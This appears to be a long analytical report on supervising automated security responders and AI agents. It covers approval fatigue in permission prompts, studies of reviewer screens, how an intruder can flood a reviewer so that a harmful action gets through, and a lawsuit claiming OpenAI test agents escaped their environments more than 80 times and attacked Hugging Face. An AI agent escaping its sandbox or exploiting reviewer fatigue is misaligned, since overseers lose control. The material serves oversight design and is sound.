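On 19 May 2026, an automated action at Google Cloud wrongly suspended the account of Railway, a company that runs other people's software. Khanduri and De Arkland, who work for Railway, give the timeline in *Incident Report* (2026).

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22:10 | Railway's monitoring pages its on-call staff |
| 22:19 | Staff discover the suspension |
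| 22:22 | They file an urgent request with Google |
| 22:29 | Google restores access to the account, but the machines stay off |
| 22:35 | Stored network routes begin to expire, and customers' software on machines outside Google becomes unreachable |
| 23:54 | All disks are ready |
| 01:38 | The network works again |
| 02:47 | GitHub, a site for sharing code, starts limiting Railway's requests, which blocks some logins |
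| 06:14 | Repairs are finished and staff keep watch |

Google reversed its decision 19 minutes after the first page, but the services took another 7 hours and 45 minutes. The outage even spread after the reversal, because the network's route directory was on the machines that were still off. GitHub's limits then slowed the recovery, since they reacted to Railway's software retrying all its failed requests at once. (The report also dates the suspension to 22:20, a minute after staff had discovered it, so at least one of its times is wrong.)

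InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026) reports that Railway's 3 million users couldn't reach their database backups during the outage. Google had not explained the suspension publicly, so it isn't clear whether its system suspected an attack, fraud or something else. In any of these cases, restoring service can take hours even if a supervisor can reverse the automated action with one command, and supervisors can find out how long it will take only by rehearsing the recovery.

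Other mistakes certainly came from security software. In spring 2026, an update caused Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, to wrongly flag some of DigiCert's root certificates as malware. Computers use these files to check that websites and programs are genuine. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates*, Defender removed them from the list of trusted certificates on affected machines. Microsoft corrected the detection, and Hanspal (2026), in *Microsoft Defender Incorrectly Flagged DigiCert Root Certificates as Malware*, told customers that a further update should restore the files automatically. The error was fairly easy to reverse because Microsoft could send the correction the same way it had sent the error.

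In April 2025, Microsoft found that it had been recording some users' login tokens, which keep people signed in, and cancelled them as a precaution. The cancellation accidentally triggered alerts that the users' credentials had leaked, and Microsoft's login service blocked accounts. Office 365 IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) describes how one administrator, locked out on a Saturday morning, found nothing about the problem on Microsoft's service status page. The administrator suspected a false alarm but reset the password anyway because it was the easiest way back in. Other organisations had several blocked accounts.

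On 30 March 2026, a firewall update stopped prison and probation staff at Britain's Ministry of Justice from logging in. The ministry's *Incident on 2026-03-30* (2026) records that the technical team learned of the problem from messages in a chat channel at 8:56. The team had a repair in place 47 minutes later but didn't consider the incident resolved until 14:39.

Smaller mistakes can last much longer. GitHub kept emergency blocking rules in place after the attacks that prompted them, and the rules began to block ordinary visitors. They blocked three or four requests in every 100,000, and GitHub learned of the problem from complaints on social media. Engineers had to search the logs of several layers of equipment, since any layer could have blocked the requests. GitHub's *When protections outlive their purpose* says emergency rules will now be temporary unless somebody deliberately makes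 them permanent.

In the last three cases, the people affected noticed the problem before any monitor detected it. Security monitors detect intruders, so an organisation also needs a way to detect wrongly blocked staff, such as counting failed logins after every new rule.

### How approval becomes a formality

If stopping a wrong action is so hard, it seems sensible to require human approval before the responder acts. Most current evidence on this comes from AI agents that write code or send email for a user and ask permission along the way. None of the experiments below involved defending a network against a live intruder, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

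In the largest test, reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. In each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, which suggests that habit was part of the problem.

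Anthropic was using the test to justify replacing human approval with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also in a practice environment, where a mistake would have no consequences for them. People guarding their own employer's servers would probably do better than 13.6%, but they would have to do much better to be reliable.

Time pressure makes people more likely to approve requests out of habit. When an intruder may be moving through the network, reading a request gives the intruder more time, and approving it feels decisive. Many people stop reading altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request didn't show what the command would do. The collection contains only failures, so it can't show how often either situation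 is harmless.

The third cause is that the supervisor often sees only the machine's summary. A message such as "Isolate server 12, suspected malware" sounds equally convincing whether the machine's analysis is right or wrong.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how much it helps to give people better information when they review an agent's requests. In one scenario, a user lets an agent send summary totals to an auditor. The agent then asks to send the auditor a file. The request looks fine, but the agent has filled the file with the raw invoices. Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions using one of four screens, and half of the requests were unsafe.

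| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. Both took their facts from a separate recorder rather than from the agent's account of itself, and a responder's approval screen could do the same. Even with the best screen, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests and took twice as long as with the shortest screen.

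*Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) proposes that an AI agent justify each containment action with its trade-offs, log records and a forecast of what happens if nobody acts. The log records are worth having, but the forecast is more doubtful, because it comes from the same agent that proposes the action and will nearly always favor approval.

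A cap stops the responder if the supervisor does nothing, but not if the supervisor keeps approving its requests. Suppose the responder asks for permission after every 20 wrongful isolations, and each request has the same chance of refusal. At a refusal rate of 13.6%, it isolates 147 computers on average before a refusal. At 76%, the rate with the best screen, it isolates 26.

Asking people to set rules beforehand doesn't necessarily help. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. One group approved or denied each action as it came up. Another began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four types of action, such as spending money or deleting something. That group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, so it still had to make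 most decisions during the task. It approved 67% of the excessive actions it was asked about, compared with 40% in the first group.

The most popular excessive action was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which hardly anyone would mind. Excluding that call, the figures are 61% and 32%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the second group saw only the actions its own rules had sent back. But a security manager who writes "ask me" beside most of the responder's actions is clearly postponing those decisions until the middle of an intrusion.

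Reviewers might pay more attention if they received fewer approval requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity and Anthropic both call approval fatigue a core vulnerability, and that Microsoft wants only uncertain or high-impact actions to reach a person. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated the effect with a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first 50 reviews and then gets steadily worse. When the reviewer saw every action, 39% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 22% when an automated filter passed on only the riskiest 72% of actions. Because the simulation assumes that reviewers tire in this way, its results are a reason to measure fatigue rather than evidence of how much it occurs.

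### When an intruder provokes the defences

An intruder may set off false alarms or lockouts on purpose, to exhaust the supervisor or make the responder do the damage. For example, many login systems lock an account after several wrong passwords, so an outsider can keep the owner out by guessing repeatedly. Elastic's *Microsoft Entra ID Exccessive Account Lockouts Detected* advises checking whether anyone got into a locked account before the lockout. It also warns that a forgotten script with an old password can cause the same pattern.

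Turan's simulation includes this kind of flooding. A harmful action follows 50 harmless ones, and the reviewer starts to tire after 25 reviews. If the filter sends 88% of the harmless actions to the reviewer, the harmful one gets through 40% of the time. If the filter sends only 26%, the reviewer is still fresh and catches the harmful action. With enough extra traffic, the attack succeeds at either rate.

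Several limits make it harder for attackers to provoke a harmful automated response. Lockouts can expire after a few minutes, and the system can block the source of the password guesses instead of the account. The automated responder should require evidence that an outsider can't easily fake before it takes a drastic step, so a lockdown should not depend on a single sensor that anyone outside can trigger. A few emergency accounts can be exempt from automated action, provided that any use of them alerts a person.

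An intruder can exploit the cap by provoking 20 pointless isolations to use up the responder's allowance, and may then meet no automatic resistance. This is another reason to alert a person when the responder reaches the cap and to give the most important servers a separate allowance.

### Testing the supervisor

The share of proposals that supervisors approve is a poor measure of how well they catch mistakes, though organisations often track it. Suppose a responder makes 1,000 proposals, of which 20 are wrong. A perfect supervisor approves 98%, but so does one who refuses one proposal in 50 at random and catches, on average, 0.4 of the 20 mistakes. Anthropic reports that its users approve 97% of permission requests and thinks many of them click by reflex. That may well be true, but the planted command is much better evidence for it than the 97% figure.

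The distinction matters when approval is a step towards more automation. *AgentSOC* (2026), a prototype for automating security operations, requires human approval for high-risk actions so that analysts come to trust it before it acts alone. If nobody has been reading the proposals, managers could easily mistake a long run of approvals for earned trust.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging supervision by how supervisors behave. The measures are how long approvals take, how often people edit or reject proposals, and who catches a wrong proposal occasionally planted as a test. If the log shows reflexive approval, the paper would class the system as one that mostly acts alone, even if its settings require human approval. This is a draft proposal for banks, with no results yet, but an alarm station could use the same measures.

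A planted proposal has to be wrong in a way a careful supervisor could discover, such as a proposal to isolate a computer that is only installing a scheduled update. The software must intercept any approval of it, so that a missed test does no harm. Testers should also count wrongly refused proposals, because otherwise a supervisor who refuses everything would get full marks.

Showing that a supervisor is reliable takes many tests. If a supervisor catches only 95% of wrong actions, the chance of passing *n* tests in a row is 0.95ⁿ. That chance is 5.1% after 58 tests and 4.8% after 59. An organisation that wants 95% confidence that its supervisors catch at least 95% of wrong actions therefore needs 59 tests without a miss. If there is one miss, it needs 93 tests in total.

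| Tests without a miss | Detection rate shown with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

At one test a week, 59 tests take more than a year, and by then some of the staff and probably the software will have changed. Pooling the results of several supervisors is quicker, but a team average can hide one person who misses nearly everything. Frequent testing will probably also inflate the results, because people find common targets more easily than rare ones. If the responder makes one real mistake a month and testers plant one a week, supervisors see about five times as many mistakes as they would without the tests.

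Planted proposals test judgement, but only a drill tests the whole process of stopping the responder. Without warning the shift, a manager could give the responder a faulty rule and let it isolate a set of spare computers, one every two seconds. The drill should time each of the four steps separately, because a stop button that is hard to find and an inattentive supervisor need different remedies. It should continue until the computers are working again, because the Railway case shows how long recovery can take.

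The stop-time test should then use the times from the slow drills instead of the average, because if the median is 220 seconds, half of all stops take longer. Some drills should be at night, when the supervisor may first have to answer a page. Before a drill in a building, someone must tell the guards and the police dispatcher, so that nobody armed responds to it.

### Should a person supervise the fastest actions at all?

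The results of Anthropic's test are also a reason to leave people out. The automated check missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Using both would have raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%, but it would also have interrupted everyone. Hsu and colleagues argue that a system that falls back to a tested safe state may be safer than one that hands over to a person who has stopped paying attention.

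Machines can also do some of the repair. Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, built software that checks an AI agent after each step, makes it contain and reverse any harm, and then ends the task. In one example, an agent copies a sensitive file to an unprotected folder, and the software makes it delete the copy. The software detected more than 90% of incidents in their tests and repaired more than 95%. However, it can look only for harm that a person or another model has already described in a rule. Deleting a file is also much easier than restarting a company like Railway.

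Another option is to give the system no power to act. Banstola and colleagues gave their assistant read-only access, so it couldn't disable an account or close a ticket, and analysts made every final decision. This ruled out wrongful automatic responses, but it also ruled out fast ones, because every response had to wait for an analyst.

A live approver adds little except delay to a single action that takes a second, but a supervisor can have time to interrupt a run of actions. Nobody could have stopped the first wrongful isolation in the example, but an attentive supervisor could have stopped the last few dozen. It is therefore reasonable to drop the approval step for fast, reversible actions and keep somebody on duty who can freeze the responder.

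Someone must also be responsible for the rules, the caps and the rollback, and know enough to change them. GitHub's blocking rules were right when engineers wrote them but became wrong over time, even though nobody had changed them. Railway had built its network to survive the loss of several machines, but one suspended account still made everything unreachable. Neither problem would have appeared on an approval screen. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems even when its automated check is on.

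About once a month, the owner should review how many mistaken actions the responder took, who noticed them, and how long the last rollback took. The owner can use the time once spent on approvals for this review. If the head of security operations then wants to raise the cap from 20 computers to 100, the help desk should first run a drill to show how long it takes to reconnect 100.

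## Allocating responsibility between people and automated monitors

Suppose a thief stole tools from a warehouse at night. A fence sensor raised an alarm, but the operator dismissed the alarm after seeing an empty yard on the camera. The camera had frozen, so the picture was an hour old. The security manager had known for a month that this camera sometimes froze and hadn't told the operators.

The thief is to blame for the theft. Working out who was responsible for failing to stop it means asking four separate questions.

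| Question | Usual term | Answer at the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Who caused the outcome? | Causal responsibility | The frozen camera and the operator's decision both contributed |
| Whose duty was it? | Role responsibility | The operator had to assess the alarm, and the manager had to deal with the camera |
| Who deserves blame? | Moral responsibility | Mainly the manager, but also the operator if the picture showed the wrong time |
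| Who is legally liable? | Liability | Perhaps the security company, if its contract with the warehouse covers such losses |

An investigator who treats these as one question can easily end up punishing the operator for a fault that only the manager could have fixed.

### How much of the action came from the person

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes measuring a person's causal responsibility by how well the machine's output predicts the person's actions over many occasions. If it predicts them perfectly, the person adds nothing of their own.

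The measure uses entropy, which is the amount of uncertainty about something. For an action *X*, it is

H(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

where *p*(*x*) is the probability of each possible action. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event that is certain has an entropy of 0. H(*X*|*Y*) is the average uncertainty that remains about the action once the machine's output *Y* is known. The person's causal responsibility is then

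H(*X*|*Y*) / H(*X*)

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm in 10% of periods. A guard acts in 90% of the periods with an alarm and in 1% of the periods without one, perhaps after hearing a noise.

1. The guard acts in 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 9.9%, of all periods. The entropy of a 9.9% chance is 0.466 bits.
2. During an alarm, the chance of action is 90%, which has an entropy of 0.469 bits. During silence it is 1%, which has an entropy of 0.081 bits.
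3. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.1 × 0.469 + 0.9 × 0.081, or 0.120 bits.
4. The guard's causal responsibility is 0.120 / 0.466, or about 0.26.

The monitor's output therefore accounts for about three quarters of the uncertainty about what the guard will do. The guard's own judgement accounts for the rest. About 60% of that remainder comes from periods when the monitor is silent, during which the guard acts rarely and without prompting.

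The value changes with the guard's habits.

| What the guard does | Causal responsibility |
|---|---|
| Acts on every alarm and never without one | 0 |
| Acts on 90% of alarms and in 1% of silent periods | 0.26 |
| Acts on 50% of alarms and in 3% of silent periods | 0.70 |
| Ignores a broken monitor and acts on other evidence | 1 |

Douer and Meyer also calculated what a perfectly rational person would do when working with a weapon that picks out targets. In their main example, the person's share of responsibility fell below 20% when the machine was more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from harmless objects, and was close to zero when it was more than three times as good. The result was the same whether the person had to approve each attack or could only veto it, because the calculation ignores time. In a fast intrusion the two arrangements differ a great deal, because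 a veto can come too late.

### Should blame follow the number?

As a monitor gets worse, a sensible guard relies on it less, so the guard's measured responsibility rises. It reaches 1 when the monitor is useless, which is also when the guard has the least information. But the guard should usually be blamed less as the monitor gets worse. Most philosophical accounts hold that people deserve blame only if they contributed to the harm and understood the situation well enough to have acted differently. A guard with a useless monitor contributes more to the harm but understands the situation less.

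A guard who ignores a working monitor also scores 1, the same as the guard whose monitor was broken, even though the first guard may deserve a lot of blame. To tell the two cases apart, an investigator has to find out whether the monitor worked and what the guard knew about it.

The measure gives other odd results. A guard who tosses a coin to decide whether to act scores 1, although that isn't good judgement. A guard who never acts has no score, because the formula divides 0 by 0. The measure also needs a long record from a period when neither the guard nor the monitor changed much, so it can't be used for most real intrusions.

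A calculated measure of human responsibility is more useful for designing a security system than for judging a guard. If the value is 0.05, the person has little real control, and the designer should either give that person better information or stop describing the system as under human control.

### Calculated, observed and felt responsibility

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* tested the measure on students at Tel Aviv University. They played factory inspectors who judged from the height of a rectangle whether an item was defective, while a red or green light showed a machine's classification of the same item. The experimenters made it harder for some students to tell good items from defective ones by increasing the overlap between their heights.

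The first experiment had 60 students and the second had 30. In the table, the calculated value is based on what a rational person would have done, and the observed value is based on what the students did. Felt responsibility is the students' own rating on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Student | Machine | Calculated | Observed | Felt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Poor judge | Poor | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
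| 1 | Poor judge | Good | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 1 | Good judge | Poor | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 1 | Good judge | Good | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| 2 | Poor judge | Good | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| 2 | Poor judge | Good, but quick to signal a defect | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The calculation predicted the order of the observed values well, but its prediction was far too low for poor judges with a good machine. These students overestimated their own ability and overruled the machine too often. With the machine's help, they were worse at telling good items from defective ones (*d*′ = 2.0) than the machine was alone (*d*′ = 2.3), so their extra responsibility came from making the decisions worse.

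The last row is the most relevant to security. That machine was as good at telling items apart as the one in the row above, but its makers had set it to avoid missing defects, so it also flagged 65% of the good items. The students then made most of the decision themselves. A fence sensor with a very low threshold probably also leaves more of the decision to the operator, because of a setting someone else chose.

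How responsible the students felt followed their observed responsibility fairly closely. It depended most on how good they thought the machine was, and less on how much they had actually contributed. An operator who wrongly believes a monitor is excellent may therefore feel less responsible than their logged actions would warrant.

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, found that the number of available choices also matters. In their simulation, 274 people oversaw a delivery drone through ten emergencies, with up to seven seconds to choose each response. The screen listed six responses, of which an AI system left six, four, two or one selectable. In the last emergency, every response led to a crash.

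People with one selectable response felt less responsible for the crash than people with two or more. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among people with two, four and six responses. Participants could always reject every response, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing couldn't save the drone.

A screen that offers an operator only "isolate this server" or "do nothing" is close to the one-response condition. Adding a second workable option, such as blocking the server's outgoing connections, might make the operator feel more responsible for the decision, but it might also make the decision worse, since participants given one response chose more accurately than everyone else. That result is somewhat biased in the AI system's favour, because the system never ruled out the right response in the first nine emergencies. The participants also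 weren't experts, and their choices had no real consequences.

### Judging a single decision

People outside the control room may judge an operator much more harshly than the operator's calculated responsibility would suggest. Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, studied a dairy where sensors signal that a milk tank is empty and ready for cleaning. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors fails and reports a full tank as empty. If the operator trusts it, detergent ruins the milk, at an average cost of 5,040 shekels. Checking the tank in person costs 750 shekels in lost production.

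Because 99.975% of the signals are right, trusting one has an expected cost of just over 1 shekel, far less than the cost of checking it. Even when the operator disagrees with a signal and thinks the tank is full, there is a 99.8% chance that it is empty. A rational operator would therefore always obey the signal, and so would have zero causal responsibility.

The researchers described some mistakes to five people at the dairy. In one case, an operator obeyed a false signal and ruined 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. A control-room operator thought this colleague had little responsibility, but the shift supervisor, the quality manager and the finance chief said the colleague was fully responsible. In another case, an operator checked a suspicious signal that turned out to be right. The supervisor, the finance chief and a production worker still held that operator responsible for the delay.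 The researchers call these opinions anecdotal, but an operator who expects blame both for trusting a signal and for checking it has little reason to do either carefully.

The managers had a point about the ruined milk. The shift supervisor had filled the tank half an hour earlier, and a tank lasts four hours on average. Checking is worthwhile once the chance of a false signal exceeds about 13%, and the chance could well be higher than that so soon after a refill. The operator may not have known about the refill, but calling the supervisor would have taken almost no time or effort. The calculated zero is an average over all signals, so we can't use it to judge whether the operator was right to trust this one.

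(Douer and colleagues add that their earlier experiments also showed people assigning more responsibility to others than to themselves. The evidence for this is mixed. In the first experiment, the average ratings were 4.3 to 5.9 for another person and 2.5 to 4.9 for oneself, but they came from different questions. When the researchers put both on a common scale, the difference almost disappeared.)

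Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, later proposed two measures for single events. One estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the person. The other scores how reasonable the chosen action was, given what the person knew at the time:

reasonableness = e^*U*(chosen action) / e^*U*(best action)

where *U* is the expected value of an action. The best action scores 1, and a much worse one scores close to 0.

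In their example, a machine signals a threat. On the machine's evidence alone, the chance of a threat is 72%, but the person has seen strong signs that nothing is wrong, and the combined evidence lowers it to 8%. With the payoffs they chose, dismissing the signal has an expected value of 7.6, and accepting it has an expected value of −8.4. The person dismisses it, and the threat turns out to be real. The person supplied 79% of the information behind this mistake, so the person's causal share is large. The decision still scores 1 for reasonableness because it was the best one available.

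This separates cause from blame better than the entropy measure does. However, the exact scores mean little because they depend on the units. An action that is 1 unit worse than the best one scores 0.37. If the same gap is measured in units a tenth the size, it becomes 10 units and the score drops to 0.00005. An investigator can use the method to ask whether an operator chose the best action, but shouldn't cite the exact scores at a disciplinary hearing.

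### Can a harm be nobody's fault?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it. A machine that learns from experience acts on rules that no person wrote and perhaps no person can read. Its maker can't foresee what it will learn, and its operator can't correct it in time. Matthias concluded that nobody can fairly be blamed for some of the harms such machines will cause, and that society must either accept this or give up the machines.

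An automated responder could fit this description. If it followed its scoring perfectly, Canale's small model learned to close alarms that had up to a 40% chance of being real. Nobody chose that threshold directly, but it followed from scores Canale had chosen, and Canale could have found the problem beforehand with a short calculation.

Another philosopher, Deborah Johnson, similarly objects that whether a responsibility gap appears depends on what people decide, because they can refuse to accept machines that nobody answers for. On this view, a company that releases a responder it can't predict is responsible for releasing it. A second objection is that the law can make someone pay without finding anyone at fault, as many countries do with the keepers of dangerous animals. This deals with liability but leaves the question of blame open.

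I find no ready answer to who is responsible when a machine does something that surprises everyone, even though its maker tested it carefully and its manager set sensible limits on it.

Such a harm may be nobody's fault. If so, the useful question is who should pay for it and who should prevent the next one.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries about the opposite problem, in which one person gets too much of the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the machine and its maker. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites findings that people tend to hold humans less responsible as vehicles become more automated, but have still assigned some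 responsibility to the occupants of fully automated cars, partly because they expected the occupants to foresee the harm.

Both arguments can be right about the same event. If nobody can trace a failure to a decision by the maker, the operator is easy to blame. But senior managers are sometimes held responsible too. When the Swiss bank UBS lost over $2 billion to an unauthorised trader in 2011, an inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on a warning from its own risk systems. The chief executive and the two heads of the trading division resigned.

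### Who took the blame at Y-12

The intrusion at Y-12 is a useful test because so many people contributed to the failure. The sensors and cameras there didn't learn, and managers had a daily list of the broken ones, so the failure wasn't a responsibility gap of the kind Matthias describes. It looked like one mainly because of how the government had divided the work, as the U.S. Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's inquiry shows.

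| Who | Duty | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| B&W Y-12, the main contractor | Overall security, including the equipment and its testing | Control of the guards, who worked under a separate federal contract |
| WSI-Oak Ridge, the guard contractor | Guards and their training | Control of repairs and of the new alarm system |
| Federal officials | Oversight of both contractors | In their view, the power to press for repairs |
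| Officers on duty | Assessing alarms | A list of what wasn't working that night |

One federal official said their instructions were to evaluate whether the mission got done, not how the contractors worked. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had also told the site in December 2011 to plan for a smaller security budget. The guard contractor responded by ending nightly patrols inside the protected area and cutting the number of roving patrols. Each party could blame another with some justification.

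On 10 August 2012, an NNSA contracting officer gave B&W Y-12 30 days to show why the government shouldn't move to end its contract. *Y-12 cameras weren't working, guards failed to react, federal letter says* (Huotari, 2012) reports that the letter blamed both contractors, criticised their poor coordination, and said that the guard company's separate contract didn't relieve B&W Y-12 of its own obligations. B&W Y-12 announced its general manager's retirement the same day. The NNSA had already put the guard contract under B&W Y-12, which at least gave one company control of both the cameras and the guards.

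Kirk Garland, the guard who found the protesters, lost his job in a letter with the same date. He had 30 years' experience at nuclear weapons sites. *Guard Scapegoated in the Y-12 Security Debacle*, by POGO, an advocacy group that investigates the US government, argues that he took the blame for a much larger failure. When POGO wrote, only Garland had been dismissed, while other employees had moved to new posts or retired.

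Garland said the stated reason was that he had turned his back on the intruders. He didn't remember doing so, and one of them, Megan Rice, told POGO that he never took his eyes off them. The Inspector General's less favourable account doesn't name the first guard to arrive, apparently Garland, but says this guard didn't draw or protect a weapon and kept looking away at other parts of the site after a supervisor asked for cover. Neither side is neutral, since Garland wanted his job back and the inquiry relied on interviews with people who had their own conduct to defend. A recording might have settled some of the dispute, but supervisors had broken the site's rules by dispatching the guards by mobile phone instead of the recorded radio system.

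Garland didn't cause the breach and couldn't have prevented it, because the protesters had already cut three fences and reached the building when he arrived. He did have a duty to secure the scene. If the Inspector General is right that he failed to do so, he deserves some blame, because if the three intruders had been armed, they could have killed him and taken his weapon.

The officer who silenced an alarm without looking outside contributed more to the breach. A glance would have been worthwhile even if an intruder was very unlikely. If POGO is right, that officer kept a job or retired.

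Elish's argument therefore mostly fits Garland's case. Garland was the nearest human and suffered the harshest penalty that POGO reports. But he had full control over what he did at the scene, and the main contractor also came under serious pressure.

### What European law requires

In a civil claim, a court usually needs to find only that someone's conduct was more likely than not a cause of the harm. Many courts can then divide the damages among the parties in proportion to their contributions. Douer and Meyer hope their measures will help with this, but a causal responsibility of 0.26 doesn't mean that a guard should pay 26% of the damages, because the figure doesn't account for whether the guard was careless.

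The European Union's AI Act sets out some duties in advance for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 applies mainly to makers, who must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware that they may over-rely on it, override its output, and stop it safely.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act sets out the duties of deployers, the organisations that use high-risk AI systems. They must follow the maker's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months in most cases, and suspend its use if it appears to present a serious risk. These duties fall on the organisation, so an employer can't meet them by naming an operator without giving that person the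 necessary support.

Much of network security falls outside these rules. The high-risk list includes safety components of critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply, but under recital 55 of the Act, components intended solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components. A program that only isolates hacked computers at a power company would therefore not be high-risk on that ground. It could become high-risk if it had a second use on the list, such as evaluating employees' behavior. Cameras that identify people by their faces from a distance are listed separately, so a building's security system is more likely to come under the rules than a network's.

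The Act as passed in 2024 applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as 2 December 2027 for the uses on the list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety laws. Anyone who has to comply should check the current consolidated text for the date in force.

Faas and colleagues warn that an organisation might try to satisfy such rules with a fake choice, such as an "approve" button beside an option that can't work, and argue that this shouldn't count as oversight. The EU's data protection law raises a similar problem. It gives people a right not to be subject to certain important decisions made solely by a machine, but an employer can respond by adding a person who nearly always agrees with the machine.

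### California's case against OpenAI

California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in tests how far a developer is liable for what its AI agents do. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in San Francisco on 16 November 2026, names two OpenAI companies and 100 defendants not yet identified.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that California accuses OpenAI of breaking the state's unfair competition law, partly by making misleading statements about how safely it tested its models. The state also claims that the testing was a public nuisance, meaning that it endangered a considerable number of people.

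The state's complaint in effect answers Matthias. The state says that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably" and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". These statements are compatible, because a company can foresee that a model trained to hack may break out of a weak test environment without knowing when or how. According to the state, OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, removed protections for the tests, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

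OpenAI objects that the state is singling it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri, who points to the technical reports the company has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. The argument that other laboratories have identified the same problem could hurt OpenAI as much as help it, since a problem every laboratory knows about is easier to foresee. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) notes that OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot".

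The fines may matter less than the other remedies. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by two companies, the total would be $400,000, which is very little for OpenAI. A court could count far more violations, such as by treating misleading statements separately. The state also wants any profits from the alleged misconduct and court orders to change how OpenAI works.

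In June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that a suspicious test didn't need to stop. They would be obvious candidates for Elish's "moral crumple zone", where people take the blame for an automated system's failure even though they had little control over it. But the state has so far named only the companies. The state's argument is about decisions made well before anyone was on call, such as where to run the tests and which protections to remove.

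No court has ruled on the claims yet. Even a clear win for California would leave much of the liability question open for other security systems. OpenAI both made the agents and ran the tests, so the court doesn't have to divide responsibility between a maker and a customer. If a hospital buys an automated responder, sets its limits too loosely and loses a server during surgery, the contract and ordinary negligence law will probably matter more than a ruling in this case.

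### Giving each duty to someone who can perform it

Douer and Meyer describe a "responsibility-authority double bind", in which a person has a duty but lacks the authority to carry it out. The federal officials at Y-12 believed they were in one. A person can also be unable to carry out a duty because they lack information, like the warehouse operator with the frozen picture, or time, like a supervisor who has to veto an action that is over in a second.

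Before an intrusion, an organisation can check how it has assigned duties by writing down what each one requires. If whoever holds a duty lacks something it requires, the organisation should supply it or give the duty to someone else. For example, no operator has time to approve an isolation when the intruder will move on in 27 seconds. The manager who decides beforehand whether the automated responder may act alone should therefore be responsible for that isolation, and the operator should be responsible only for stopping a series of wrong isolations.

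The entries can also stop being true during a shift. If a camera fails at two in the morning, the operator can no longer assess alarms in its area from the console. The operator must then report the fault and send a guard to any alarm there, and the manager on call must arrange a substitute.

The table covers an organisation with both a guarded site and a computer network. The times come from the invented examples in earlier sections where possible, and a real organisation should replace them with times from its own drills.

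| Who | Duty | Authority | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Tell customers how often the monitor misses intruders and raises false alarms | Can delay or withdraw an update | Test results and customers' reports of errors | Before each sale or update |
| Maker | Provide a stop control that works when the responder is misfiring | Controls the design | Results of customers' stop drills | Before the responder goes into use |
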